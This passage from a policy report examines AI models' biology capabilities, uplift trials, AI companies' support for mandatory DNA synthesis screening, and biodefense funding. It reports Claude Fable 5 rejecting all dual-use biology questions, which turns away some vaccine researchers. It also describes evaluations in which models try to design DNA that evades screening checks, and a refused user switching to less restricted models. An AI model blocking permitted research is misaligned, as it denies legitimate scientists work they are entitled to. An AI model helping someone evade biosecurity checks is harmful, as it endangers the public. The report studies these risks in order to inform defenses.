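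The virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, and Time reported 37.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with each virologist on questions from that person's own field, o3 did better than 94 percent of them, according to *An Expert Virology Benchmark* by the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the test. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only virology questions had more than quadrupled.

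The test measures whether a model can give good advice to someone who asks a good question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that it does not directly measure whether the model would agree to help with something harmful, whether the experiment would work, or how much better a person would do with the model's help. Anthropic did not treat an expert-level score as proof of danger either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the virologists' average, but Anthropic had decided that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

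By 2026 it was not unusual for a model to score at the level of human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a model that scored about as well as the experts on SecureBio's virology and human pathogen tests, but no better than other open-source models. This makes the tests less useful as a warning sign for any particular new model. It also strengthens the argument for DNA screening, because open models have now reached expert level.

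The virology test paper recommended that AI companies themselves keep the most dangerous virology skills out of public AI systems and check the identity of researchers who needed access to them. The Center for AI Safety reported that xAI added safeguards in response to the paper.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

In Anthropic's main test of uplift, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for how someone could acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

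The group with only the internet averaged 25 percent, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 had multiplied scores by 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The Opus 4 result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3.

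That was reasonable because the groups were so small and each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. But the trial was badly suited to showing that a model was dangerous. If the internet-only group scores 25 percent, a perfect score is only four times as high, so no model could have reached the fivefold mark. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic's other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27. Slightly older Claude models had beaten them on 18.

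OpenAI relied more on expert opinion. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and others with laboratory experience, in some cases turning days of research into minutes. They also said that a beginner would still need practical skill and judgment, and that some of the agent's mistakes could have wasted months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The specialists' judgments about how much the agent would help other people are weaker evidence than watching those people use it.

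Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, observed people using AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

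Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people will get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

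These results are consistent with the UK institute's finding that language models gave novices a large advantage in writing virus protocols. All of this work was done on computers, where language models are most useful.

### A randomized trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in an equipped laboratory in four-hour sessions, without a teacher.

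The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3 safeguards. The companies' safety filters were off. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a person completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. These tasks represented the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

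But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The other measures mostly favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

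Hong and colleagues then combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. But it is probably the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

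Participants' conversations with the models help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial did not test DNA screening, because the researchers supplied the DNA and participants never had to order it or get past a provider's checks. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but according to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to choose a more favorable one later.

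### Why people read the evidence both ways

Someone who thinks the companies exaggerate the risk can point out that the laboratory trial is the most realistic test and found no benefit on its main measure. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, overestimating both the novices and the models. Even the top of the plausible range for a typical task, 2.62 times, is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic was comparing grades for written plans.

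Someone who takes the warnings seriously can reply that the participants used models from mid-2025 and that developers have since released more capable ones. The participants were also ordinary volunteers, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might try harder and for longer than eight weeks, possibly with some training. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst case.

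Both readings are partly right because the studies measured different things. AI models clearly give novices much better answers and plans than the internet does. In mid-2025, that gave a typical novice at most a modest advantage in a laboratory, and nobody can infer from these trials how large the advantage is with the models of late 2026. The signatories of the June 2026 letter cited models outperforming virologists but still called the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

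### From a suggestion to a request for a law

After its March 2025 filing, OpenAI appears not to have mentioned screening publicly until *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025. The company expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology and described how it would make them safer. It argued that other developers might be less careful while the tools for synthesizing biological material became easier to get, so society also needed defenses outside AI models.

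OpenAI wrote that these defenses "could include strengthened nucleic acid synthesis screening", building on President Trump's May order. It also listed better detection of new pathogens, infrastructure that could withstand biological threats, and investment in biosecurity. This position was new for OpenAI but cautious. Trump had already told his science office to strengthen the screening rules, and OpenAI did not ask for a law or for rules covering buyers without federal money, or say who should pay.

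In the same post, OpenAI announced a biodefense summit for July. It planned to bring together selected government researchers and nonprofits to discuss the risks and how its models could speed up research on treatments and other defenses. NTI later confirmed that the meeting took place. OpenAI's description of the agenda was general and did not mention screening.

By then the companies' own tests had given them a more direct reason to care about screening. Anthropic had used a SecureBio test in which a model tries to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past a provider's checks. The Claude models could sometimes do one or the other, but none managed both. ChatGPT agent partly succeeded at a simulated task of obtaining a pathogen by evading "a well-established governance mechanism", which OpenAI did not name. If models get better at such tasks, the companies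 that build them will be among the first to know, and weak screening will become a bigger problem.

Neither company made a clear request based on this in the following months. Anthropic's announcement of its ASL-3 safeguards dealt with the company's own protections, and its July response to the AI Action Plan did not mention screening.

OpenAI did not mention DNA screening when Lehane (2025) sent OSTP another set of proposals in October, although the office was by then almost three months late with its new screening rules. Lehane asked the office to help AI companies avoid a lengthy export-licensing process when they tested models for CBRN risks with vetted staff. He again proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked with CAISI. His letter was mostly about electricity and easing regulation, but it had a full section on national security where a sentence on screening would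 have fitted.

OpenAI's position became much firmer on 4 June 2026, when Altman signed the open letter calling for legislation to make screening mandatory. Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed, so these three leaders had backed mandatory screening by that date at the latest. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed too. OpenAI published its own biodefense plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), on the same day.

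The companies' findings probably made them more willing to support screening. In OpenAI's case the connection is explicit, because it raised screening while preparing for a "High" rating. But the findings don't explain why the companies took another year to make a firm request, since Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 safeguards by May 2025 and OpenAI had given two models its "High" rating by August. A more likely explanation is that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized a letter with a specific demand that the companies' leaders could sign.

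## Biodefense funding and AI models sold as biodefense tools

DNA screening can stop a dangerous order, but it can't stop an outbreak that has already begun. OpenAI's biodefense plan, published on the same day as the June 2026 letter, proposed that governments use AI to help detect outbreaks sooner and produce treatments faster.

AI companies now ask governments to fund biodefense, fund some of it themselves, and supply models to the people who work on it. These activities are easy to confuse because much of what the companies give is access to their own products.

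### What OpenAI wants governments to pay for

None of the four industry filings on the AI Action Plan had requested biodefense money, and OpenAI's June 2025 post mentioned investment in biosecurity only in general terms. In the 2026 plan, OpenAI was more specific. It wanted governments to:

- pay for facilities where scientists can check whether AI-assisted research is correct
- support manufacturing, including "surge capacity", the ability to make much more of a vaccine or treatment in an emergency
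- modernize procurement, the process by which agencies buy things
- connect AI tools to existing public health and biodefense institutions

OpenAI gave no sums and did not say which agencies should receive the money, so legislators would have to work out most of the budget themselves. OpenAI did not request stockpiles of vaccines or protective equipment in the plan. On disease surveillance, it wanted health agencies to identify useful tasks and provide places to test AI tools, but it did not ask them to monitor more places or people. The plan lists better respirators and cleaner indoor air as things that AI might help to develop.

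That list is natural for a company that sells AI. A government that started by considering the threat might first fund something that uses very little AI, such as masks for hospital staff.

The UK government later announced similar spending, promising £100 million on 24 October 2026 for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will try to detect new threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the lab will be an independent nonprofit, and that public bodies such as the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory will take part. The government did not give a start date or say how many years the money has to last.

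Another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and to countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That brings the public total to £165 million. It is unclear whether the AI companies proposed the lab, but they are contributing to it.

### What the companies and the OpenAI Foundation have given

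| Date | Recipient | Support | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Valthos, a biosecurity software startup | Part of a $30 million investment | OpenAI invested alongside two venture capital firms |
| November 2025 | Red Queen Bio, a startup developing countermeasures | Part of a $15 million investment | OpenAI was the lead investor |
| Summer 2026 | SecureBio's disease detection team | $17.2 million | Grant from the OpenAI Foundation |
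| October 2026 | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic | Credits, model access and technical support |

The UK contributions are by far the largest, but neither company promised cash. OpenAI will provide computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide model credits, access and technical staff. These terms come from the government's announcement, as published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

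Calling this a £300 million lab would be misleading because the total includes credits, which let the lab use a model without paying. A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and the lab can't use it to hire virologists, whom it will need for work that a model can't do. So far, the government's £100 million is the only money announced for the lab.

OpenAI supplied less of the money invested in the startups than some headlines suggest. Valthos raised its $30 million from OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital together, according to OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). Its software analyzes biological sequences and looks for ways to adapt existing medicines to a new threat. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called Valthos the first biosecurity investment OpenAI had considered, according to MedPath's *Valthos Secures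 $30 Million to Develop AI-Powered Biodefense Platform Against Biological Threats*.

Red Queen Bio followed three weeks later. Its co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi said the company wanted the AI industry's defenses to grow at least as fast as the abilities of people trying to misuse models (The Star, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2025). The company plans to identify threats AI could enable and develop countermeasures before anyone needs them. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* lists Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures among the other investors.

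Founders of both startups signed the June 2026 letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. The list of signatories published by FAI, the think tank that helped organize the letter, includes Kathleen McMahon of Valthos, and Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko of Red Queen Bio. OpenAI had invested in both companies, but neither's main product is DNA screening, so a mandate would not obviously bring them customers. Gary Abel, who also signed, has a more direct interest because he co-founded Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening software and receives free access to an OpenAI model.

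The OpenAI Foundation can afford to give much more than this. The nonprofit owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That month the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion during the year. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million.

Biosecurity will receive only part of the billion, which also has to cover medical research, jobs and community programs. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the Foundation's AI resilience program, which aims to help society withstand the risks of AI. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Within biology, he gave priority to defenses that work against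 any pathogen, and he named protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as technologies to strengthen. The Foundation therefore seems more willing than the company to pay for defenses that don't need an AI model.

Some of the money goes to organizations that also comment on AI companies or test their models. OpenAI chose 14 grant recipients from more than 400 applications. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which has commented on OpenAI's safeguards. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported that the group's grant would fund an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI.

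SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models. It said that its evaluators and its detection team have separate leadership and budgets, that the grant can fund only detection, and that the Foundation placed no limits on what any part of SecureBio may publish. These are good protections against direct pressure, but they can't entirely remove the temptation to stay on good terms with a donor that may give more later.

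### Does the early-warning system work?

The SecureBio grant pays for one of the more concrete biodefense projects. SecureBio wrote in *Building a three day early warning* that it had "shown that pathogen-agnostic detection works" but still had to show that detection could be fast enough to be useful.

Most disease surveillance checks samples for pathogens on a list, so it could miss one engineered to match nothing on that list. SecureBio collects wastewater and nasal swabs and uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the DNA and RNA in a sample without targeting particular pathogens. Software then flags suspicious sequences, such as those that look engineered. Almost everything in a wastewater sample is harmless, so finding a rare virus requires reading an enormous amount of genetic material. SecureBio's target is 80 billion read pairs a week, where each pair comes from the two ends of one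 short fragment.

The process took fourteen days from collecting a sample to getting a usable result, and SecureBio aims to cut that to three within a year. Saving eleven days would matter a great deal in a fast outbreak. Infections would grow about thirteenfold in that time if they doubled every three days, and about threefold if they doubled every week.

Three developments support the claim that detection already works: SecureBio and its partners have greatly expanded their wastewater sequencing, validated software for finding engineered sequences, and put an AI system for reviewing flags into regular use. This is fairly good evidence that the separate parts work. It is much weaker evidence that the whole system would catch an attack, because the new grant also pays for some basic checks. SecureBio still has to confirm that it isn't systematically missing whole classes of virus, and it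 will have people look for gaps an attacker could exploit. It also did not say how many people would have to be infected before the system detected an attack, which is probably what a health official would most want to know.

The project provides little evidence about whether AI gives defenders an advantage. SecureBio expects most of the extra speed to come from faster sample transport, automated laboratory preparation and better use of computers, with little new research. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because supplies were too expensive. Money was the main limit, and SecureBio expects a system able to protect a whole country to need much more. That supports the case for public spending on surveillance, which OpenAI's plan did not directly request.

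### Who gets the less restricted models

OpenAI's main product for this work is GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research released in April 2026. The first customers were vetted US organizations, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind*. These customers had to show a commitment to legitimate health research and strong governance and security. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

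The model differs from ordinary ChatGPT in what it refuses. OpenAI trained a later version "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", according to the company's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, and relies mainly on checking who gets access. It can also monitor use and withdraw access, and its rules forbid dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in Trump's May 2025 order.

DNA providers also rely on customer checks and have found them difficult. OpenAI has the further problem that a misused model can reveal information immediately, whereas a DNA provider can hold an order for review.

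In May 2026 OpenAI started a program for groups that build defenses, which it announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their tools. Academic, nonprofit and commercial teams from any country can apply. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US and allied government bodies. The early partners include:

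- **Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory**, which is studying how AI can help it design and assess countermeasures
- **Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory**, which intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and for research on new threats
- **The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)**, an international group that funds vaccine development and is working on an Ebola outbreak in central Africa

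These were plans at the time of the announcement, so they show who was interested but not yet any results. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI also told reporters it was moving to bring in federal public health agencies.

Buntz listed a $200 million Defense Department pilot among OpenAI's other government work. In *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, Jackson (2025) found it notable that OpenAI published its June 2025 warning about biology one day after accepting that contract. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI issued the warning to win business, because neither writer described the pilot as a biodefense contract and a company of that size makes announcements often.

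The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities, but it did not mention a Microsoft program. Under Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, its Claude Fable 5 model rejects all dual-use biology questions, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Answers to dual-use questions could help someone make a medicine or a weapon, so this rule will also turn away some vaccine researchers unless they have special access.

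Google DeepMind has made a looser promise to the UK lab than OpenAI and Anthropic have. It will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialized science models.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

OpenAI calls its approach "defensive acceleration" and believes frontier AI "should meaningfully advantage" people working to prevent and respond to biological threats. OpenAI has not shown that its models achieve this goal.

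There are decent reasons to think these models might help legitimate scientists more than attackers. A vetted vaccine laboratory gets a model that answers difficult questions, many of which the model available to strangers refuses. The laboratory also has equipment and trained staff, which seem to matter a lot. OpenAI's own specialists thought that ChatGPT agent could greatly speed up people with laboratory experience, while novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained at most a modest advantage. If experienced people benefit most, most of the benefit should go to legitimate scientists, who far outnumber skilled attackers.

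Defenders also benefit from these models if nobody ever attacks. The Ebola strain that CEPI is working on has no licensed vaccine, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak an emergency in May 2026. A model that shortened the search for a vaccine would be worth having for such outbreaks alone.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker has to succeed with one pathogen, while a health service has to notice the outbreak, find a treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to everyone who needs it. AI can speed up the search for a treatment much more easily than it can speed up a clinical trial or build a factory. Valthos claims that its software could cut the time between identifying a threat and developing a response from months to hours, but it will need drug companies to make and distribute whatever it develops. OpenAI acknowledged in its plan that progress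 in biology depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems.

The defenders' better access to models may not last either. Openly released models already match virologists on some tests, and anyone can run them without vetting. Vetting can also fail when a customer with a dangerous project belongs to a respectable institution, because the affiliation can make them look more trustworthy. Leong described a person from a military research institute who asked Claude for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the person used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to try less restricted models.

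Intent is also hard to judge from the science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine." A model that is unusually good at biology therefore helps both attackers and defenders unless something else distinguishes them. GPT-Rosalind did better than 95 percent of human experts at a task involving RNA sequences, which shows that it is capable but not which group it will help more.

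The claim is most believable for defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as early detection, because an attacker can't evade them just by choosing a different virus. For vaccines and treatments, it is still mostly a hope. OpenAI promised in its plan to help measure how much models increase the risk of misuse and how much they improve defenses. Those results could resolve some of this uncertainty, particularly if outsiders can check them.

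### Making money from the risk

These arrangements let a company profit from a risk it helps create, and that incentive is a problem even if nobody at the company planned it. OpenAI trains models it thinks could help a novice make a weapon, sells vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions, owns shares in startups that develop countermeasures, and asks governments to make buying easier. Strict safeguards on the ordinary models also make special access more valuable.

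Much of OpenAI's support is free or goes to work that doesn't require its products, which is the best evidence against a cynical reading. OpenAI covers the cost of access for the developers it sponsors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, and SecureBio will spend its grant largely on speeding up and expanding its own system. Free access can still benefit OpenAI commercially, because a laboratory that builds its tools around one model may find it expensive to switch once the free period ends.

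The companies reply that they can't deal with the danger alone. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*, Altman wrote that new threats from AI will require "a society-wide response". OpenAI also argued that defenders should have strong tools before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. Altman is right that a society-wide response is needed, because if OpenAI stopped selling models tomorrow, other capable models would remain, and governments would still need vaccines and surveillance.

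But the reply doesn't show that governments should buy those defenses from AI companies. Zaremba compared AI with electricity, which became safe through layers of protection such as insulated wires, independent testing and the National Electrical Code. The comparison is helpful, but electrical codes also restrict what people in the industry may install. By the same reasoning, public spending on biodefense should accompany safety rules for AI developers.

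A government can avoid the worst of the problem by deciding which defenses it needs before it talks to suppliers, and by comparing AI tools with simpler measures like masks and air filters. The UK lab has some protection because it will use models from several competing companies. It could still favor projects that use a lot of AI, since the companies are giving it credits for their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. That is not improper in itself, but it is a good reason for the government to publish how the lab chooses its projects and what it pays for models once the credits run out.

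## 2026: the campaign for a mandatory screening law

At the start of 2026, no federal law required DNA providers in general to screen their orders. The 2024 Framework set conditions for federally funded buyers, but President Trump had told his science office to revise or replace it, and the new version was months late. On 29 January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would require screening for sales to US customers. Several DNA companies had endorsed it by the following week. The heads of the largest AI companies called for a screening law in June, but Congress had not passed one by mid-November.

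A mandatory screening law would depart from earlier practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the subject to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private groups.

### What S. 3741 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would leave most of the technical detail to the Commerce Department. Commerce would have one year to write binding rules and would then have to review them at least every two years.

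The rules would apply to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, including companies based abroad. They would also apply to companies that make or resell synthesis machines for the US market. Resellers appear only in the part of the definition about machines, so a distributor that buys finished DNA and resells it might not be covered. Laboratories that already own a benchtop synthesizer would have no new duties.

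Commerce would decide what goes on an official list of sequences of concern for the US market, after consulting other agencies, companies and researchers. Members of the public could suggest additions confidentially. Commerce could also add a sequence provisionally through a fast procedure, perhaps after software detects it in a new scientific paper.

The fast procedure would help with a newly discovered pathogen. It would help much less with a sequence that someone designed with AI and never published, because providers would only have to screen for what was on the list. Cotton and Klobuchar partly addressed this by telling NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does. Such models could eventually catch a dangerous design that resembles nothing known.

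Providers would also have to verify who their customers are and whether they are legitimate. Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from this check, and providers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. The exemption should save a lot of work, since most orders are harmless. But it is looser than the 2024 Framework, which, as revised that September, called for providers to assess every customer's identity. It could also let someone buy a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces without ever proving who they are.

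To catch split orders, the bill would require each provider to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system without exposing customers' private data. Commerce or an independent organization would run the system. How well it worked would depend on the rules Commerce wrote. The bill requires providers to have "the ability" to submit information but does not explicitly require them to submit it. It covers orders for "potential sequences of concern", but a buyer who splits an order is trying to keep each piece from looking like one.

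The provisions on audits are stronger. Auditors would check whether providers had examined orders and customers properly, and would try to get past their screening at random intervals. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. These checks would go well beyond the 2024 Framework's signed statements and the industry consortium's one-time test of new members.

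Anyone who receives federal funds would have to buy from a compliant provider. This requirement is broader than the 2024 rule, which covered only federally funded life-sciences research. The bill sets no penalty for buyers who ignore the requirement, so funding agencies would presumably have to enforce it through grants and contracts.

The attorney general could sue a provider that failed to screen or that gave false information. A court could order the provider to stop, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organization, with both limits rising with inflation. The text does not make clear whether these limits apply to each violation or to a whole case, which would make a big difference to a company that had shipped hundreds of unscreened orders. The enforcement clause also mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.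 A committee could easily fix both problems.

S. 3741 places no duty on AI developers and does not mention artificial intelligence. Its other parts would set up a program at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of which federal agencies oversee biological risks. Cotton and Klobuchar described screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader strategy.

### The bill's first supporters

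The first companies to back the bill publicly were the ones it would regulate. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), released on 4 February, named four supporting companies: the DNA providers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and Aclid, which sells screening software. It named no AI company. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, also endorsed the bill.

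Twist and IDT already screened their orders, so the bill would mainly force competitors to do the same. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA provider Ansa Biotechnologies, supported the bill for that reason in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the worry about being undercut is fair.

Gammack also warned that a mandate would not be enough by itself. AI may be able to redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function without resembling any known pathogen or toxin. A law that permanently required today's screening methods would become outdated, which is a good reason for the two-year reviews in S. 3741.

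Opponents of a mandate argued that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could be expensive for small companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Quartz summarized. The decision is subjective in difficult cases, but providers already make these judgments separately and in private. An official list would at least let people see who was responsible for a judgment and request a change.

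### Who signed the June letter

The June 2026 letter gave the campaign much better-known supporters. The two think tanks that organized it gathered more than 120 signatures from groups that often disagree about AI:

| Group | Some of the people who signed |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer |
| Other AI researchers | Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects AI, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI |
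| DNA providers | The heads of Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and Ribbon Bio, and the chief technology officer of ATUM |
| Scientists | The Nobel laureate David Baker, Drew Endy of Stanford, Kevin Esvelt of MIT |
| Former officials | Christine Wormuth and Richard Danzig, who led the Army and the Navy, and Gerald Parker, a former White House biosecurity director |
| Technology founders and investors | Paul Graham of Y Combinator, Patrick Collison of Stripe |

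Kapoor's signature is perhaps the most informative. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a skeptical book about what AI can do, and is unlikely to endorse an alarming forecast from an AI company. He could sign this letter because its case for screening did not depend on such a forecast. Its admission that the evidence on present threats is "genuinely mixed" probably helped broaden its support.

FAI's published list of signatories has five people from OpenAI and its foundation, two each from Google and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. Nobody signed as a representative of Amazon, Nvidia or xAI.

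Some DNA companies were missing too. Nobody signed from Ginkgo or from GenScript, one of the consortium's five founders, and IDT's only signatory was a staff scientist. But IDT and Ginkgo had endorsed S. 3741 in February, so a missing signature is not good evidence of opposition. The same caution applies to Amazon, Nvidia and xAI.

### How the letter differs from the bill

The signatories asked Congress to act "this session" and praised current legislative efforts without naming a bill. Their main requests, that DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines check sequences and verify customers, match S. 3741. The letter and the bill differ on recordkeeping and the role of the states.

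The signatories wanted providers to record every order, to help investigators and because they thought people would be less likely to misuse DNA they knew was traceable. S. 3741 has no recordkeeping requirement. Commerce might be able to add one, since auditors can't easily check past decisions without records, but a rule written for auditors might not require providers to keep the right information for long enough to help the FBI. Recordkeeping is the most useful addition the letter proposes, and it would be simple to add because, according to the letter, many of the largest providers already record their orders.

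The bill's shared system is meant to detect split orders by finding a suspicious combination before the buyer has all the pieces. Records help later, once something has gone wrong or investigators have another reason to suspect someone. They can't replace the shared system, because traceability won't deter an attacker who is willing to be caught.

The signatories wanted a consistent national standard, but they also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. S. 3741 has no clause on state laws, so state rules could continue alongside the federal ones unless the two conflicted, and the bill would not guarantee a single standard.

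The request was notable because it came from the heads of companies that dislike state regulation of AI. In 2025, both OpenAI and Google had asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. The two subjects do differ, because a state writing a DNA law could copy guidelines that providers had followed for years, while states had no comparable standard for AI. But it is also easier for a company to accept different rules in each state when they apply to another industry.

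California had already tried to regulate providers in the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2021. A new proposal, Assembly Bill 1864, sought state requirements similar to those in S. 3741. Gammack gave California credit for acting but thought a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. He is right that a buyer could have DNA sent to a state without a screening law. A large state's law could still improve screening elsewhere, because a provider may prefer screening all its customers to running a separate system for Californians.

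### What a signature commits a company to

Signing the letter did not oblige the AI companies to do anything, such as pay for screening, share information with providers or support a particular bill. Their leaders' names appeared on it four months after the DNA companies endorsed S. 3741 itself. Endorsing a bill is a stronger step than signing a letter, because the company accepts a specific text, including the parts it dislikes.

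A public endorsement still helps a bill's sponsors, who can tell colleagues that the technology industry wants the measure. The signatures also drew press coverage that a bill about DNA orders would not normally get. But an endorsement doesn't show how hard a company worked to get the bill passed. Lobbying disclosures that list S. 3741, testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, or a letter supporting AB 1864 in California would be better evidence. A company that spends heavily on lobbying could, at very little extra cost, ask its lobbyists to raise the bill in meetings they already hold.

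### Other bills in Congress

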